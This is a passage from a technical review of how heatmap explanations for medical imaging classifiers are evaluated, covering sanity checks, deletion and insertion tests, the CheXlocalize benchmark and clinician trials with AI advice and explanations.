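4. Compare each new map with the original. One measure is the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two maps order the pixels identically and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

A variant randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others intact. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

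Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because its maps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomised. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, failed in the same way. Both methods' maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines the objects in an image without using a network. On a radiograph, such a map might trace the border of a mass whether or not the classifier had responded to the mass.

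This result affects the explainability failure ratio, because Venugopal and colleagues produced M.CheXNeXt's heatmaps with guided Grad-CAM. Adebayo and colleagues tested other networks, mainly on everyday photographs and small images of digits and clothes, so their result may not fully apply to M.CheXNeXt. If it does, many of M.CheXNeXt's 104 passes and 16 failures depended more on how the X-ray looked than on what the classifier had learned.

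For some methods, the result depends on how the evaluator compares the maps. One example is integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. In its map for a photograph of a bird, the bird was still visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. When they took into account whether each pixel counted for or against the bird, the correlation fell to about zero almost immediately.

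The test can reject a method but cannot establish that it is faithful, because a method that used the weights only to generate a random pattern would also pass. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that results also depend on how the evaluator draws the new weights, and that randomised networks may be less smooth and so produce noisier gradients. A map could therefore change because of this noise rather than because it had reflected anything the network learned. Even so, the test takes little compute and needs no annotations, and Arun and colleagues later applied it to chest radiographs.

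### Deleting and restoring parts of the image

A more demanding approach is to change the image and check whether the model's output changes as the map predicts. Selvaraju and colleagues did this for Grad-CAM in 2016 by comparing its maps with occlusion maps on 2,510 photographs. The rank correlation was 0.254, compared with 0.168 for guided backpropagation. They correctly concluded that Grad-CAM was the more faithful method, but 0.254 is far from perfect agreement.

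*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) defined the deletion and insertion tests that most researchers now use. In the deletion test, the evaluator starts with the full image, hides regions from brightest to dimmest on the heatmap, and records the model's output after each step. If the map is faithful, the output falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and restores regions in the same order, so a faithful map gives a large area.

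In an invented example, a classifier gives a film with a treated pneumothorax a score of 0.9. It outputs 0.1 when everything is hidden. The chest drain adds 0.6 to that, the edge of the collapsed lung and the shoulder add 0.1 each, and the heart adds nothing. The faithful map ranks the regions in that order. The other map looks more plausible because it puts the lung edge first, followed by the heart, the shoulder and the drain.

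| Regions hidden | Output, faithful map | Output, plausible map |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| All 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Area under deletion curve (lower is better)** | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| **Area under insertion curve (higher is better)** | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| **Hit on the radiologist's outline** | No | Yes |

Deletion and insertion both favour the map that reveals the drain, and the hit rate favours the other.

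The four regions in this example act independently, but regions in a real image may not. If either the drain or the lung edge is enough for the classifier to flag the film, hiding one of them changes nothing, and a map that correctly ranks both at the top looks wrong after the first step. Deletion and insertion can also favour different kinds of map. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharper maps do better on deletion and more spread-out maps on insertion.

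The most serious weakness is that a partly hidden image is unlike any in the classifier's training data. A radiograph with a black square over the lung does not look like an ordinary radiograph of a healthy or diseased lung. If the output falls, the evaluator cannot tell whether the cause is the missing evidence or the unfamiliar image.

Poolpol and colleagues show how much this matters. They trained a transformer on 792 breast MRI samples to distinguish malignant lesions, benign lesions and no lesion. They then repeated the deletion test on 116 test samples, hiding patches in steps of 5% and using several methods to hide them. One method painted the patches a black darker than anything in the test images. Another, attention masking, excluded the patches from the transformer's computation.

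| Order in which patches were hidden | Deletion area, black patches | Deletion area, attention masking |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM (a variant of Grad-CAM) | 0.358 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |

With black patches, the best heatmap was hardly better than a random order, probably because a few such patches disrupted the network wherever they were. With attention masking, the same heatmaps were clearly better than random. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout were the best two methods with every replacement and never differed by more than 0.01, so Poolpol and colleagues' conclusion that the ranking depends strongly on the replacement seems too strong for the top two. The replacement did affect whether the test could distinguish a good map from a random one. Their classifier was also fairly weak, with 57% accuracy,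 although it ranked malignant cases better than the others.

Attention masking works only for transformers. For other networks, one option is to hide the highlighted pixels in all the training images and train the network again, so that its training data includes hidden patches. Poolpol and colleagues cite research in which several heatmap methods did little better than random under this procedure. But the retrained network may rely on features that the original did not use.

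### Information curves

Blurring images instead of blacking them out is another way to make the altered images less strange. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* uses information curves, which work like insertion but have a different horizontal axis. The evaluator begins with a completely blurred image, restores pixels in steps, starting with those the heatmap ranks highest, and runs the classifier after each step. The accuracy information curve plots the share of images classified correctly, and the softmax information curve plots the probability of the correct class.

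The horizontal axis shows how much information the partly restored image contains, not how many pixels the evaluator has restored. The study measures this by the entropy of the image's grey levels:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

where p_i is the share of pixels with grey level *i*. A uniformly grey image has an entropy of 0 bits, and one with four equally common grey levels has 2 bits. A heatmap gets a large area under the curve if accuracy returns while the entropy is still low. This stops a method from gaining credit by restoring a few pixels that happen to contain most of the image's detail. However, entropy calculated from grey levels takes no account of where the pixels are, so scrambling the image would leave it unchanged.

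The study applied both curves to nine networks, using the same brain MRI collection as Akter and colleagues and a set of COVID-19 radiographs that has no outlines. ScoreCAM and XRAI generally did best, but on the softmax curves, random masks sometimes beat established methods. This is probably because scattered pixels give the network a rough version of the whole image, while a concentrated map restores one region and leaves the rest blurred. Blurring therefore reduces the problem of unfamiliar images but doesn't remove it.

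### Keeping only cases where the outlined region matters

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, found a way to make overlap itself a test of faithfulness. If an evaluator first establishes that the model's answer depends on the region inside the radiologist's box, a faithful map should highlight that region. They took 6,170 annotated findings from three collections of chest radiographs and asked six vision-language models whether the image showed evidence of each one. They then applied three filters:

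1. Keep the case only if the model answers correctly.
2. Use RadEdit, an image generator, to repaint the area inside the box without the finding. Keep the case only if the model's answer changes.
3. Repaint everything outside the box instead. Keep the case only if the answer stays the same.

When the models answered directly, 1,880 of the 37,020 combinations of model and question passed (5%). Another 2,060 passed when the models reasoned step by step first. Even among correct direct answers, the share that passed ranged from 3.5% to 34%, depending on the model and the collection. Some of the others could have failed for reasons other than shortcuts. Every question concerned a finding that was present, so a model that tended to answer "yes" would be correct without using the image. RadEdit may also have failed to remove some findings convincingly.

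The team compared 11 existing methods with one of their own, MedFocus, on the direct-answer cases that passed. The table gives the mean IoU for some of these methods as a percentage.

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 8.5 | 20.3 |
| Occlusion | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.7 | 9.4 | 13.1 |
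| MedFocus | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 |

Gradient-weighted attention scored highest of the existing methods on two of the three collections, but only because its maps were so broad that they covered nearly all of every finding and much of the rest of the image. The other existing methods' failure to beat it there is stronger evidence against them than the percentages are.

The percentages depend partly on the cut-off, which kept only the brightest tenth of each map. When Xiong and colleagues chose a cut-off for each method separately, the average IoU of integrated gradients rose from 13.2% to 26.4%. MedFocus still led with 37.9%. It blacks out named structures, such as the left lung or the heart, and reports the one whose removal most reduces the probability of the model's answer. It takes its list of structures from ImaGenome, which may help explain why it did much better on ImaGenome than on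 VinDr-CXR.

MedFocus also worked better with black boxes than with realistic repainting, which gave an average IoU of 32.3%. Black boxes may therefore do less harm when the evaluator compares a few large structures than when a deletion test hides dozens of small patches.

The filters show that the model needed the boxed region, but it may have used other regions too, and a map that highlighted those would lose points unfairly. The filters also exclude incorrect answers, and probably findings that a radiologist judges from the whole film, such as the width of the heart relative to the chest. The models tested answer questions in words, so the results may not apply to ordinary classifiers.

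### Results that change with the network and the method

In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues found no heatmap method faithful enough for developers to test once and then use everywhere. They compared 11 methods on a convolutional network (ResNet-50), a vision transformer (ViT-Base) and CLIP, which has the same design as the transformer but was trained to match images with captions. They used everyday photographs and ten medical image collections, including CT, ultrasound and microscopy. For each network, they ranked the methods on six measures, including deletion, insertion and information curves, and averaged the ranks.

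| Overall rank | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad (averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) | 1 | 11 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Occlusion | 3 | 5 | 1 |

Grad-CAM did well on ViT-Base in the benchmark, but Chapagai and colleagues thought it explained their transformer poorly. They compared its heatmaps with radiologists' outlines, which none of the benchmark's six measures uses.

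An average rank does not show how far apart the methods are. On one measure of faithfulness, the scores were so close that the order may mean little. One of the six measures is stability, meaning how little the map changes when the image changes slightly, and methods that did well on it often did poorly on faithfulness. The medical images were mostly small ones that the researchers had enlarged, and the benchmark excluded both available chest radiograph collections because their classes were too unbalanced. The benchmark is good evidence that rankings do not transfer between networks, but a developer cannot use it to choose a method for chest radiographs.

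*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, a position paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses chest radiographs and three networks, each with an AUROC above 0.99. With LayerCAM, InceptionV3 had the most stable heatmaps, with an IoU of 0.777. With Grad-CAM++, its IoU was 17.3% lower, and DenseNet201 had the most stable heatmaps. The paper argues that developers should name the heatmap method in any stability claim they submit to a regulator. Stability would still not establish faithfulness, because, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out, an unfaithful map can highlight the same irrelevant region every time.

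Many evaluations still rely on looking at the maps. In *Seeing Isn't Always Believing*, Panboonyuen (2026) trained five networks on 1,190 lung CT slices from 110 patients, with accuracies from 83% to 89%. The paper defines scores for localisation, faithfulness and consistency but reports no results for any of them, and bases its conclusions on heatmaps for ten slices. Panboonyuen writes in the abstract that Grad-CAM becomes much less faithful for the vision transformer, but in the results credits the transformer with the most precise maps. DenseNet-161's maps often highlighted the edge of the image, which Panboonyuen interprets as a sign of a shortcut. The network could equally be sound and the maps unfaithful, and hiding the edge of the image would have been a simple way to test this.

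### Faithful maps of bad evidence

Critics of this view reply that a clinician needs to know whether the evidence is medically sound, which a faithfulness score does not measure. In the invented example, the map that ranked the drain first scored very well on deletion and insertion. A map that correctly showed another classifier responding to the lung edge could get the same scores. Only someone who knows that a drain is a treatment can tell which classifier is sound. Poolpol and colleagues accept that a faithful explanation can be clinically uninformative if the model relies on a confounder.

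Defenders can answer that they would use both tests, starting with faithfulness. Once a map has passed that test, comparing it with the outline provides information about the classifier, and a mismatch is a reason to check for a shortcut. Akter and colleagues recommend reporting localisation and faithfulness separately, partly because a training method in their experiment improved localisation but had mixed effects on faithfulness.

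A classifier can be faulty even if its heatmaps pass both tests. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) examined a DenseNet that detected pneumothorax well on films from the collection it was trained on but less well on films from another. In 15 of its 18 confident true positives, Grad-CAM highlighted the upper right lung, a reasonable place to find a pneumothorax. But it highlighted the same area in all eight confident false positives, which suggests that the network had learned to respond to that area whether or not it contained free air. If so, the maps were faithful and often plausible, but the classifier was still unsound. Comparing true positives with false positives revealed the problem, although the numbers are small and the study did not test whether the maps were faithful.

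A heatmap shows where the evidence is but not how the classifier interprets it. Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025), in *From Explainable to Explained AI*, therefore call it a measurement rather than an explanation. They define an explanation as a description in words that predicts the model's output on new images, so experiments can prove it wrong. They tested one such explanation, that well-organised tissue lowers the risk score, on a network that estimates risk from colorectal cancer slides. When they moved the viewing window slightly to include healthy glands, the score rose. Grad-CAM highlighted the glands but could not have shown that the higher score contradicted the explanation.

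Schirris and colleagues then gave GPT-4o the explanation and written descriptions of 132 tissue patches, and had it predict whether the network's score for each patch would be high or low. Its AUROC was 0.62, compared with 0.55 with a deliberately irrelevant explanation about cows and camels. A much simpler explanation, that tumour cells raise the score and immune cells lower it, also reached 0.62. The method could therefore distinguish a relevant explanation from a reversed one, which scored 0.38, but not a detailed account of the network from a crude one.

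## The view that tested accuracy and clinicians' performance matter more than explanations

As Schirris and colleagues point out, a heatmap shows where the evidence is but not how the classifier interprets it. This is also a reason to rely less on explanations, a position Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) defend in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. They conclude that doctors cannot use current methods to determine whether to believe a particular diagnosis, and that thorough testing of the classifier is the better safeguard.

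### Where, but not why

Their main example is a chest radiograph that a classifier has labelled as pneumonia, with a heatmap that is bright over a patch of dense lung, the edge of the heart and a large blood vessel. The classifier may have responded to any of these, or to a texture that comes from the scanner. A doctor who looks at the map will tend to assume that it responded to the dense lung, because that is what the doctor would have used. The map then seems to confirm reasoning that the doctor supplied.

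Babic and colleagues made a related argument in 2021, reported in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*. They argued that an explanation added afterwards gives people "ersatz understanding" because they feel that they understand the system, while the decisions still come from the opaque model.

Even if tests show that a heatmap method is faithful for 90% of images, a doctor cannot tell from one patient's map whether it is among the other 10%. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can describe how a system works in general, but they do not think any current method can confirm that an individual decision is correct.

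Proponents of this view would rely on validation rather than explanations, testing the classifier at the hospital that developed it and at others. Doctors already judge some drugs this way. Pharmacologists still debate how paracetamol relieves pain, but doctors prescribe it because trials have shown that it does.

### Whether validation can replace explanations

Validation usually means comparing a classifier's outputs with study-level labels, which is the very test that hides shortcuts such as chest drains.

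*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes an intensive care model, built by Deasy and colleagues, that predicted deaths from hospital records. On closer inspection, a priest's visit turned out to be a strong predictor of imminent death. Priests visit dying patients in many hospitals, so the model might have passed a test at another hospital and failed only where visiting habits differed. Anyone who saw "priest's visit" among the predictors would recognise the problem. A heatmap is less helpful because it does not name the feature it highlights.

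*Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* describes poor performance on data from new sources as a common reason for using explanations. Developers want to know whether a model depends on the disease or on quirks of the data.

Supporters of validation can answer that it should measure performance in subgroups and at outside hospitals as well as overall AUROC. An earlier study led by Oakden-Rayner showed, without needing a heatmap, that a pneumothorax classifier performed worse on patients without chest drains.

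Subgroup tests need enough cases. The invented test set of 1,000 radiographs described earlier included only 20 pneumothoraces without a drain. If a classifier found 16 of them, its sensitivity would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 92%. Narrowing that interval to about five percentage points either side would take roughly 250 such cases, or 12,500 radiographs collected in the same way. Heatmaps could still help before this testing, because a developer who sees them repeatedly highlight drains might think to test that subgroup.

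Ghassemi and colleagues object mainly to a different use, in which a clinician looks at a heatmap to decide whether to trust a single diagnosis. Researchers can test that use directly by giving explanations to some clinicians and not to others.

### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran such a trial with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants reviewed descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest radiograph. For each patient, they judged separately how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were to be a cause. Accuracy was the share of these judgments that were correct, according to The Hospitalist.

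Participants diagnosed two cases without AI, with a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They diagnosed six more with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from deliberately biased models. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the predictions with or without heatmaps.

The biases were crude. For example, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes a model that rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, which gave clinicians a visible reason to distrust it.

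| Change in accuracy from baseline, percentage points (95% interval) | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not, but the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The heatmaps could therefore have prevented more than half of the harm from these models or made it slightly worse. Model quality mattered much more. Without heatmaps, clinicians were 14.2 points more accurate with the standard model than with the biased ones, a difference about six times the apparent benefit of adding heatmaps to the biased models.

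A localisation score would have flagged some of these heatmaps. Another University of Michigan site carries a version of Malcom and Smith's article that shows a patient without pneumonia whose heatmap clearly highlighted features outside the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. An auditor looking for misplaced heatmaps would probably have rejected this one, so the trial is stronger evidence against using heatmaps to warn clinicians at the bedside than against using them in an audit. The participants were also not radiologists, who might have noticed more.

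Trials of clinicians, like tests of accuracy, can fail to show that a model relies on the wrong feature. If all the patients with pneumonia in Jabbour and colleagues' study had been elderly and all those without it younger, the model that relied on age would have been right about pneumonia every time, and clinicians who followed it would have scored better.

### What explanations add to good advice

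Heatmaps also seem to add little when the AI is mostly right. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. They were correct 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when they also had a SmoothGrad heatmap. The 0.8-point gain with the heatmap equals about seven of the 875 readings and was not statistically significant.

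Less specialised readers may gain more from being shown where to look. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reports in *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* that Gaube and colleagues gave physicians advice and marked the area of the radiograph that had determined the prediction. Internal medicine and emergency physicians became significantly more accurate, while radiologists' slight improvement was not significant. But the mark also shows where the abnormality is, so it may have helped by supplying part of the answer, whether or not it explained anything.

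Marks can do harm for the same reason. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Bernstein and colleagues in which readers did worse when they saw deliberately incorrect computer marks.

### Explanations in words

Unlike a heatmap, a vision-language model can give a reason for its diagnosis. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether such reasons help 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 published cases that included CT or MRI images. A control group worked without AI, and three other groups each saw GPT-4 output in a different format: one diagnosis with little or no reasoning, five ranked diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis (a chain of thought).

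| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over control, percentage points (95% interval) | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Ranked list | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Chain of thought | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

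Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists catch the model's errors. Their figures support this only in comparison with the ranked list, since radiologists shown the reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those shown a single diagnosis. When the chain-of-thought diagnosis was right, radiologists followed it in 94.0% of cases with a faulty explanation and 90.8% with a sound one, so they do not seem to have checked the reasoning closely.

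Part of the benefit probably came from more accurate advice. GPT-4 got one more case right with chain of thought than with the single diagnosis, which could account for up to 5 points of the 7.2-point difference between those groups. When the researchers kept only cases in which every format was equally right or wrong, chain of thought had no significant advantage. But this check also removed cases in which the format could have mattered most, and a separate analysis that adjusted for correctness still favoured chain of thought.

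A trial published in *Radiology* in August 2026 varied the AI's accuracy much more. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that Song and colleagues had ten readers diagnose 100 chest cases. RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, a vendor's blog post, adds that each reader worked first unaided and then with one of two models, assigned at random. GPT-5, given radiologists' written descriptions of the images, was right in 76% of cases, while GPT-4o, given the images themselves, was right in 27%. Both the model and its input differed, so the gap does not isolate the effect of the descriptions. Both models gave reasons for their suggestions.

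Higher-quality reasons made readers more likely to accept a suggestion, whether it was right or wrong. They cut the odds of rejecting a correct suggestion by 21% and raised the odds of accepting an incorrect one by 71%. In one case, the model mistook a solitary fibrous tumour of the lung's lining for a synovial sarcoma. Its reasons scored four out of five for quality, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis.

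The overall effect of better reasons therefore depends on how often the model is right. As an invented example, suppose that readers would otherwise reject 20% of correct suggestions and accept 40% of incorrect ones. Applying the two odds ratios changes these figures to 16.5% and 53.3%. The model would have to be right more than about 79% of the time for readers to accept more extra correct suggestions than extra wrong ones. A reader who rejects a wrong suggestion may still give another wrong answer, but the example shows how better explanations could make decisions worse.

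More expert readers had 0.54 times the odds of accepting an incorrect suggestion. Persuasive errors are therefore most likely to mislead less expert readers, who most need help.

### Trust and reading time

Clinicians' opinions of an explanation are a poor substitute for measuring their decisions. In Gaube and colleagues' study, radiologists became more confident without becoming significantly more accurate. Spitzer and colleagues' participants rated the three formats as similarly helpful, but those who saw the ranked list followed far more wrong diagnoses. In a survey described in the 2026 systematic review, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM highly for understandability and trust. High trust is desirable only if the model is trustworthy, which this kind of survey does not test.

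The study with the strongest design in the review randomly assigned 118 people to one of three kinds of explanation. Counterfactuals, which show how the image would have to change to get a different diagnosis, scored higher than LIME and another heatmap method on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The participants were not experts, so clinicians might have responded differently.

Explanations can also slow people down. Lago and colleagues cite an experiment by Fuxin and colleagues in which ordinary heatmaps did not change how long people took to answer questions about an image classifier. With a more detailed format, which showed how combinations of image regions affected the output, people took 140% longer. Adding interactive arrows to the detailed format cut response times by 30% and raised accuracy by 30%, so presentation mattered as well as content.

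Decision time and text length may also explain some of the gain from chain of thought. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for decision time and for the lengths of the model's output and the radiologists' answers, the advantage of chain of thought over the control group fell from 12.2 points to 4.6. This adjustment is hard to interpret because the control group had no model output to read.

### Usefulness as the last of four criteria

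Lago and colleagues, who work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), propose a framework that combines several of these concerns. It evaluates an explanation in a fixed order:

1. **Consistency.** The explanation should change little when the image changes slightly.
2. **Plausibility**, measured against the reference annotation.
3. **Fidelity**, their word for faithfulness.
4. **Usefulness.** It should help clinicians do the task more accurately or more quickly.

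They demonstrated the first three on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained one lesion. Because a computer had generated the images, the researchers knew exactly where each lesion was. They trained an object detector on simulated fatty breasts with lesions of 7-millimetre radius, then tested it on 5-millimetre lesions to make the task harder. They compared heatmaps from Eigen CAM, which displays the main pattern of activity in the feature maps, with heatmaps from Ablation CAM, which switches off parts of the network and measures the effect on the output.

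When Lago and colleagues changed the radiation dose or rotated the images, the heatmaps changed noticeably even though the detector's accuracy stayed stable. Some rotations were as large as 50 degrees, so not all of these tests involved the small changes that the criterion describes. Ablation CAM's heatmaps matched the lesions much better than Eigen CAM's.

To test fidelity, the team randomised layers of the network and removed from each image the region that was brightest on its map. They judged Ablation CAM the more faithful method, partly because its maps and the detector's accuracy both changed. But in one of their examples of high fidelity, removing the brightest region changed the heatmap a lot and left the prediction the same. In a deletion test, that result would count against the original map.

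The order also means that an evaluator who stops when a map fails on plausibility never learns whether the map faithfully showed the classifier relying on a shortcut. Lago and colleagues themselves advise measuring plausibility and fidelity independently, which is easier if the evaluation continues after a map fails one test.

They put usefulness last to save money, since testing it requires medical professionals to do the task with and without the explanation. They did not run this test. Anyone persuaded by Ghassemi and colleagues would give its result the most weight, because an explanation could pass the other three tests and still not improve clinicians' decisions.

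### What a reporting checklist asks for

Lago and colleagues also propose a scorecard for developers to report the explanation method, its intended users, its known failures and its results on the criteria. The scorecard could show localisation next to accuracy, but Lago and colleagues set no pass marks and present the framework as a starting point for discussion.

*Best Practices and Checklist for Reviewing Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Imaging Papers*, a guide for journal reviewers by the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, has 36 items. One is about explanations, and reviewers use it to check whether a paper "uses explainability methods to demonstrate a reasonable and/or new explanation". Another covers the main performance metric and the reasons for choosing it, and a third covers the analysis of incorrect predictions. None calls for a localisation score, alone or combined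 with accuracy.

The wording of the explainability item could encourage selective reporting, since a few well-chosen heatmaps are enough to demonstrate a reasonable explanation. An author could print three convincing maps beside a high AUROC, and no item on the list would prompt a reviewer to ask how many of the other correct diagnoses had maps that highlighted the wrong area.

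## How well heatmaps match radiologists' outlines

Researchers measure how often a classifier's heatmaps land on the finding by comparing them with radiologists' outlines over hundreds of images, since a few well-chosen examples cannot show this. The heatmaps usually match those outlines less closely than do outlines drawn by a second group of radiologists or by a network trained for the task. The cause of the mismatch is harder to establish, because the classifier may rely on something outside the finding, the heatmap may misrepresent a classifier that does rely on the finding, or the radiologist's outline may be wrong or incomplete.

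### Measures that use the whole map

The hit rate uses only the map's highest point, and IoU depends on a cut-off. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, avoided both limitations by treating the map as a classification of each pixel as inside or outside the outline. At a given cut-off, precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the outline, and recall is the share of the outline that the map highlights. The precision-recall curve plots one against the other at every cut-off, and the area under it runs from 0 to 1. Neither precision nor recall counts the pixels correctly left dark, which make up most of a film and would inflate the area under an ROC curve.

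For example, suppose a film is divided into 100 squares, 10 of which contain a consolidation. The heatmap gives five of those 10 squares a brightness of 0.9 and the other five 0.3. It gives five squares outside the consolidation 0.6 and the rest 0.

| Cut-off | Squares highlighted | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
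| 0.2 | 15 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 100 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Multiplying each rise in recall by the precision at that cut-off and adding the results gives an area of 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.83. IoU for the same map could range from 0.10 to 0.67.

Another measure that needs no cut-off is the share of the heatmap's total brightness (its mass) that lies inside the outline. Here it is 6.0 out of 9.0, or 0.67. This share depends on the map's contrast, whereas the precision-recall area depends only on how the pixels are ranked by brightness. Squaring every value would raise the share to 0.71 and leave the area at 0.83.

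The size of the finding affects both measures. If a map is unrelated to the finding, its precision at any cut-off will on average equal the share of the film that the outline covers. A score of 0.10 would therefore be no better than chance for this consolidation but well above chance for a small nodule. Coarse maps can also score low on small findings even when they highlight the right place. If a nodule fills one sixteenth of a grid cell and the map highlights exactly that cell, precision, IoU and the share of mass inside the outline are all about 0.06. The hit rate is not limited in this way, but it depends on whether the centre of the cell happens to lie on the nodule.

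Some measures give almost any heatmap a high score. In *Is our attention misplaced?*, Zhu, Noseworthy and Doyle (2026) counted the pixels where the heatmap matched the radiologist's marks, including pixels blank in both. Agreement was 88% for a convolutional network and 95% for a vision transformer on chest radiographs, and 95% and 97% on mammograms. The reported sensitivity, specificity and accuracy imply that about a third of the chest films were abnormal. If the marks covered 10% of each abnormal film, a blank heatmap would have scored 97% on the chest films. It would have scored higher than both networks unless the marks covered more than about 16%.

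### The CheXlocalize benchmark

CheXlocalize, a Stanford collection of outlined chest radiographs, let researchers compare heatmaps with radiologists on the same films. Two radiologists, with 18 and 27 years of experience, outlined every finding that a panel had labelled as present, and these outlines became the reference. Three other radiologists then independently outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. Their agreement with the reference outlines is the human benchmark.

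The team that built the collection tested seven heatmap methods on ten findings, using 668 test films from 500 patients. Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 generally did best, but its average IoU was 24% below the human benchmark (95% interval 18 to 30) and its average hit rate was 29% below (23 to 36). The gap was largest for lung lesions, at 76% on IoU and 66% on hit rate. Chapagai and colleagues later found a similar gap on CheXpert films, with hit rates of 0.575 and 0.381 for their two classifiers and 0.888 for radiologists.

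The cut-off does not seem to explain the result, because the comparison with radiologists did not change significantly whether the team used an automatic rule or a cut-off tuned to give the best IoU on separate films. The size and shape of the finding mattered much more. The predicted IoU was 0.57 higher for the largest outline than for the smallest, and 0.43 lower for the most elongated than for the most compact. Several separate areas of disease on one film made no significant difference to either measure, although the maps often merged them into one large patch.

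### Support devices and consolidation

The classifier recognised support devices, such as pacemakers, catheters and breathing tubes, very well, with an AUROC of 0.969. But the heatmap's peak fell on a device in only 35.5% of the films scored, and the mean IoU was 0.163. The radiologists' outlines are unlikely to be the main cause of this poor match, because the second group of radiologists placed their points inside the outlines more than 90% of the time.

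The coarseness of Grad-CAM's maps could explain many of the misses. The team describes the maps as grids of 14 by 14 cells, each nearly 3 centimetres wide on a 40-centimetre film, while a catheter is only a few millimetres wide. But the classifier may also have used other evidence. The radiologists were told not to outline the wires and stickers of heart monitors, which are common on patients who have tubes and catheters. If a classifier used these to predict the label, a faithful map would miss every outlined device. The benchmark cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

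For consolidation, by contrast, the heatmap's IoU was 128% higher than the human benchmark, so it matched the first two radiologists' outlines more than twice as closely as the other three radiologists did. The heatmap also had a higher IoU for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), but its hit rate was not significantly higher than the radiologists' for any finding.

One possible reason is that consolidation often has no sharp edge, so radiologists can agree on where it is and still draw very different outlines. If the reference outline covers 100 squares and a second radiologist outlines only the densest 20 of them, the IoU is 0.20. A broad heatmap that covers 80 of the 100 squares and 70 others scores 80/170, or 0.47. Both locate the consolidation, but their IoUs differ because the heatmap covers a larger area.

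### Why scoring only true positives matters

The three benchmark radiologists knew which findings were present and only had to locate them, whereas the classifier had to detect them first. To keep the classifier's diagnostic errors out of the comparison, the CheXlocalize team scored only films on which the finding was present and the classifier had produced a map for it. The results therefore describe how well the maps locate findings the classifier has already detected.

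The score can change greatly when it includes films the classifier got wrong. In Wienholt and colleagues' experiment, Grad-CAM's mean IoU was more than four times as high for true positives alone as it was when missed findings and false alarms were counted as zero. Both figures are correct, but the first doesn't show how often the classifier gave no location at all.

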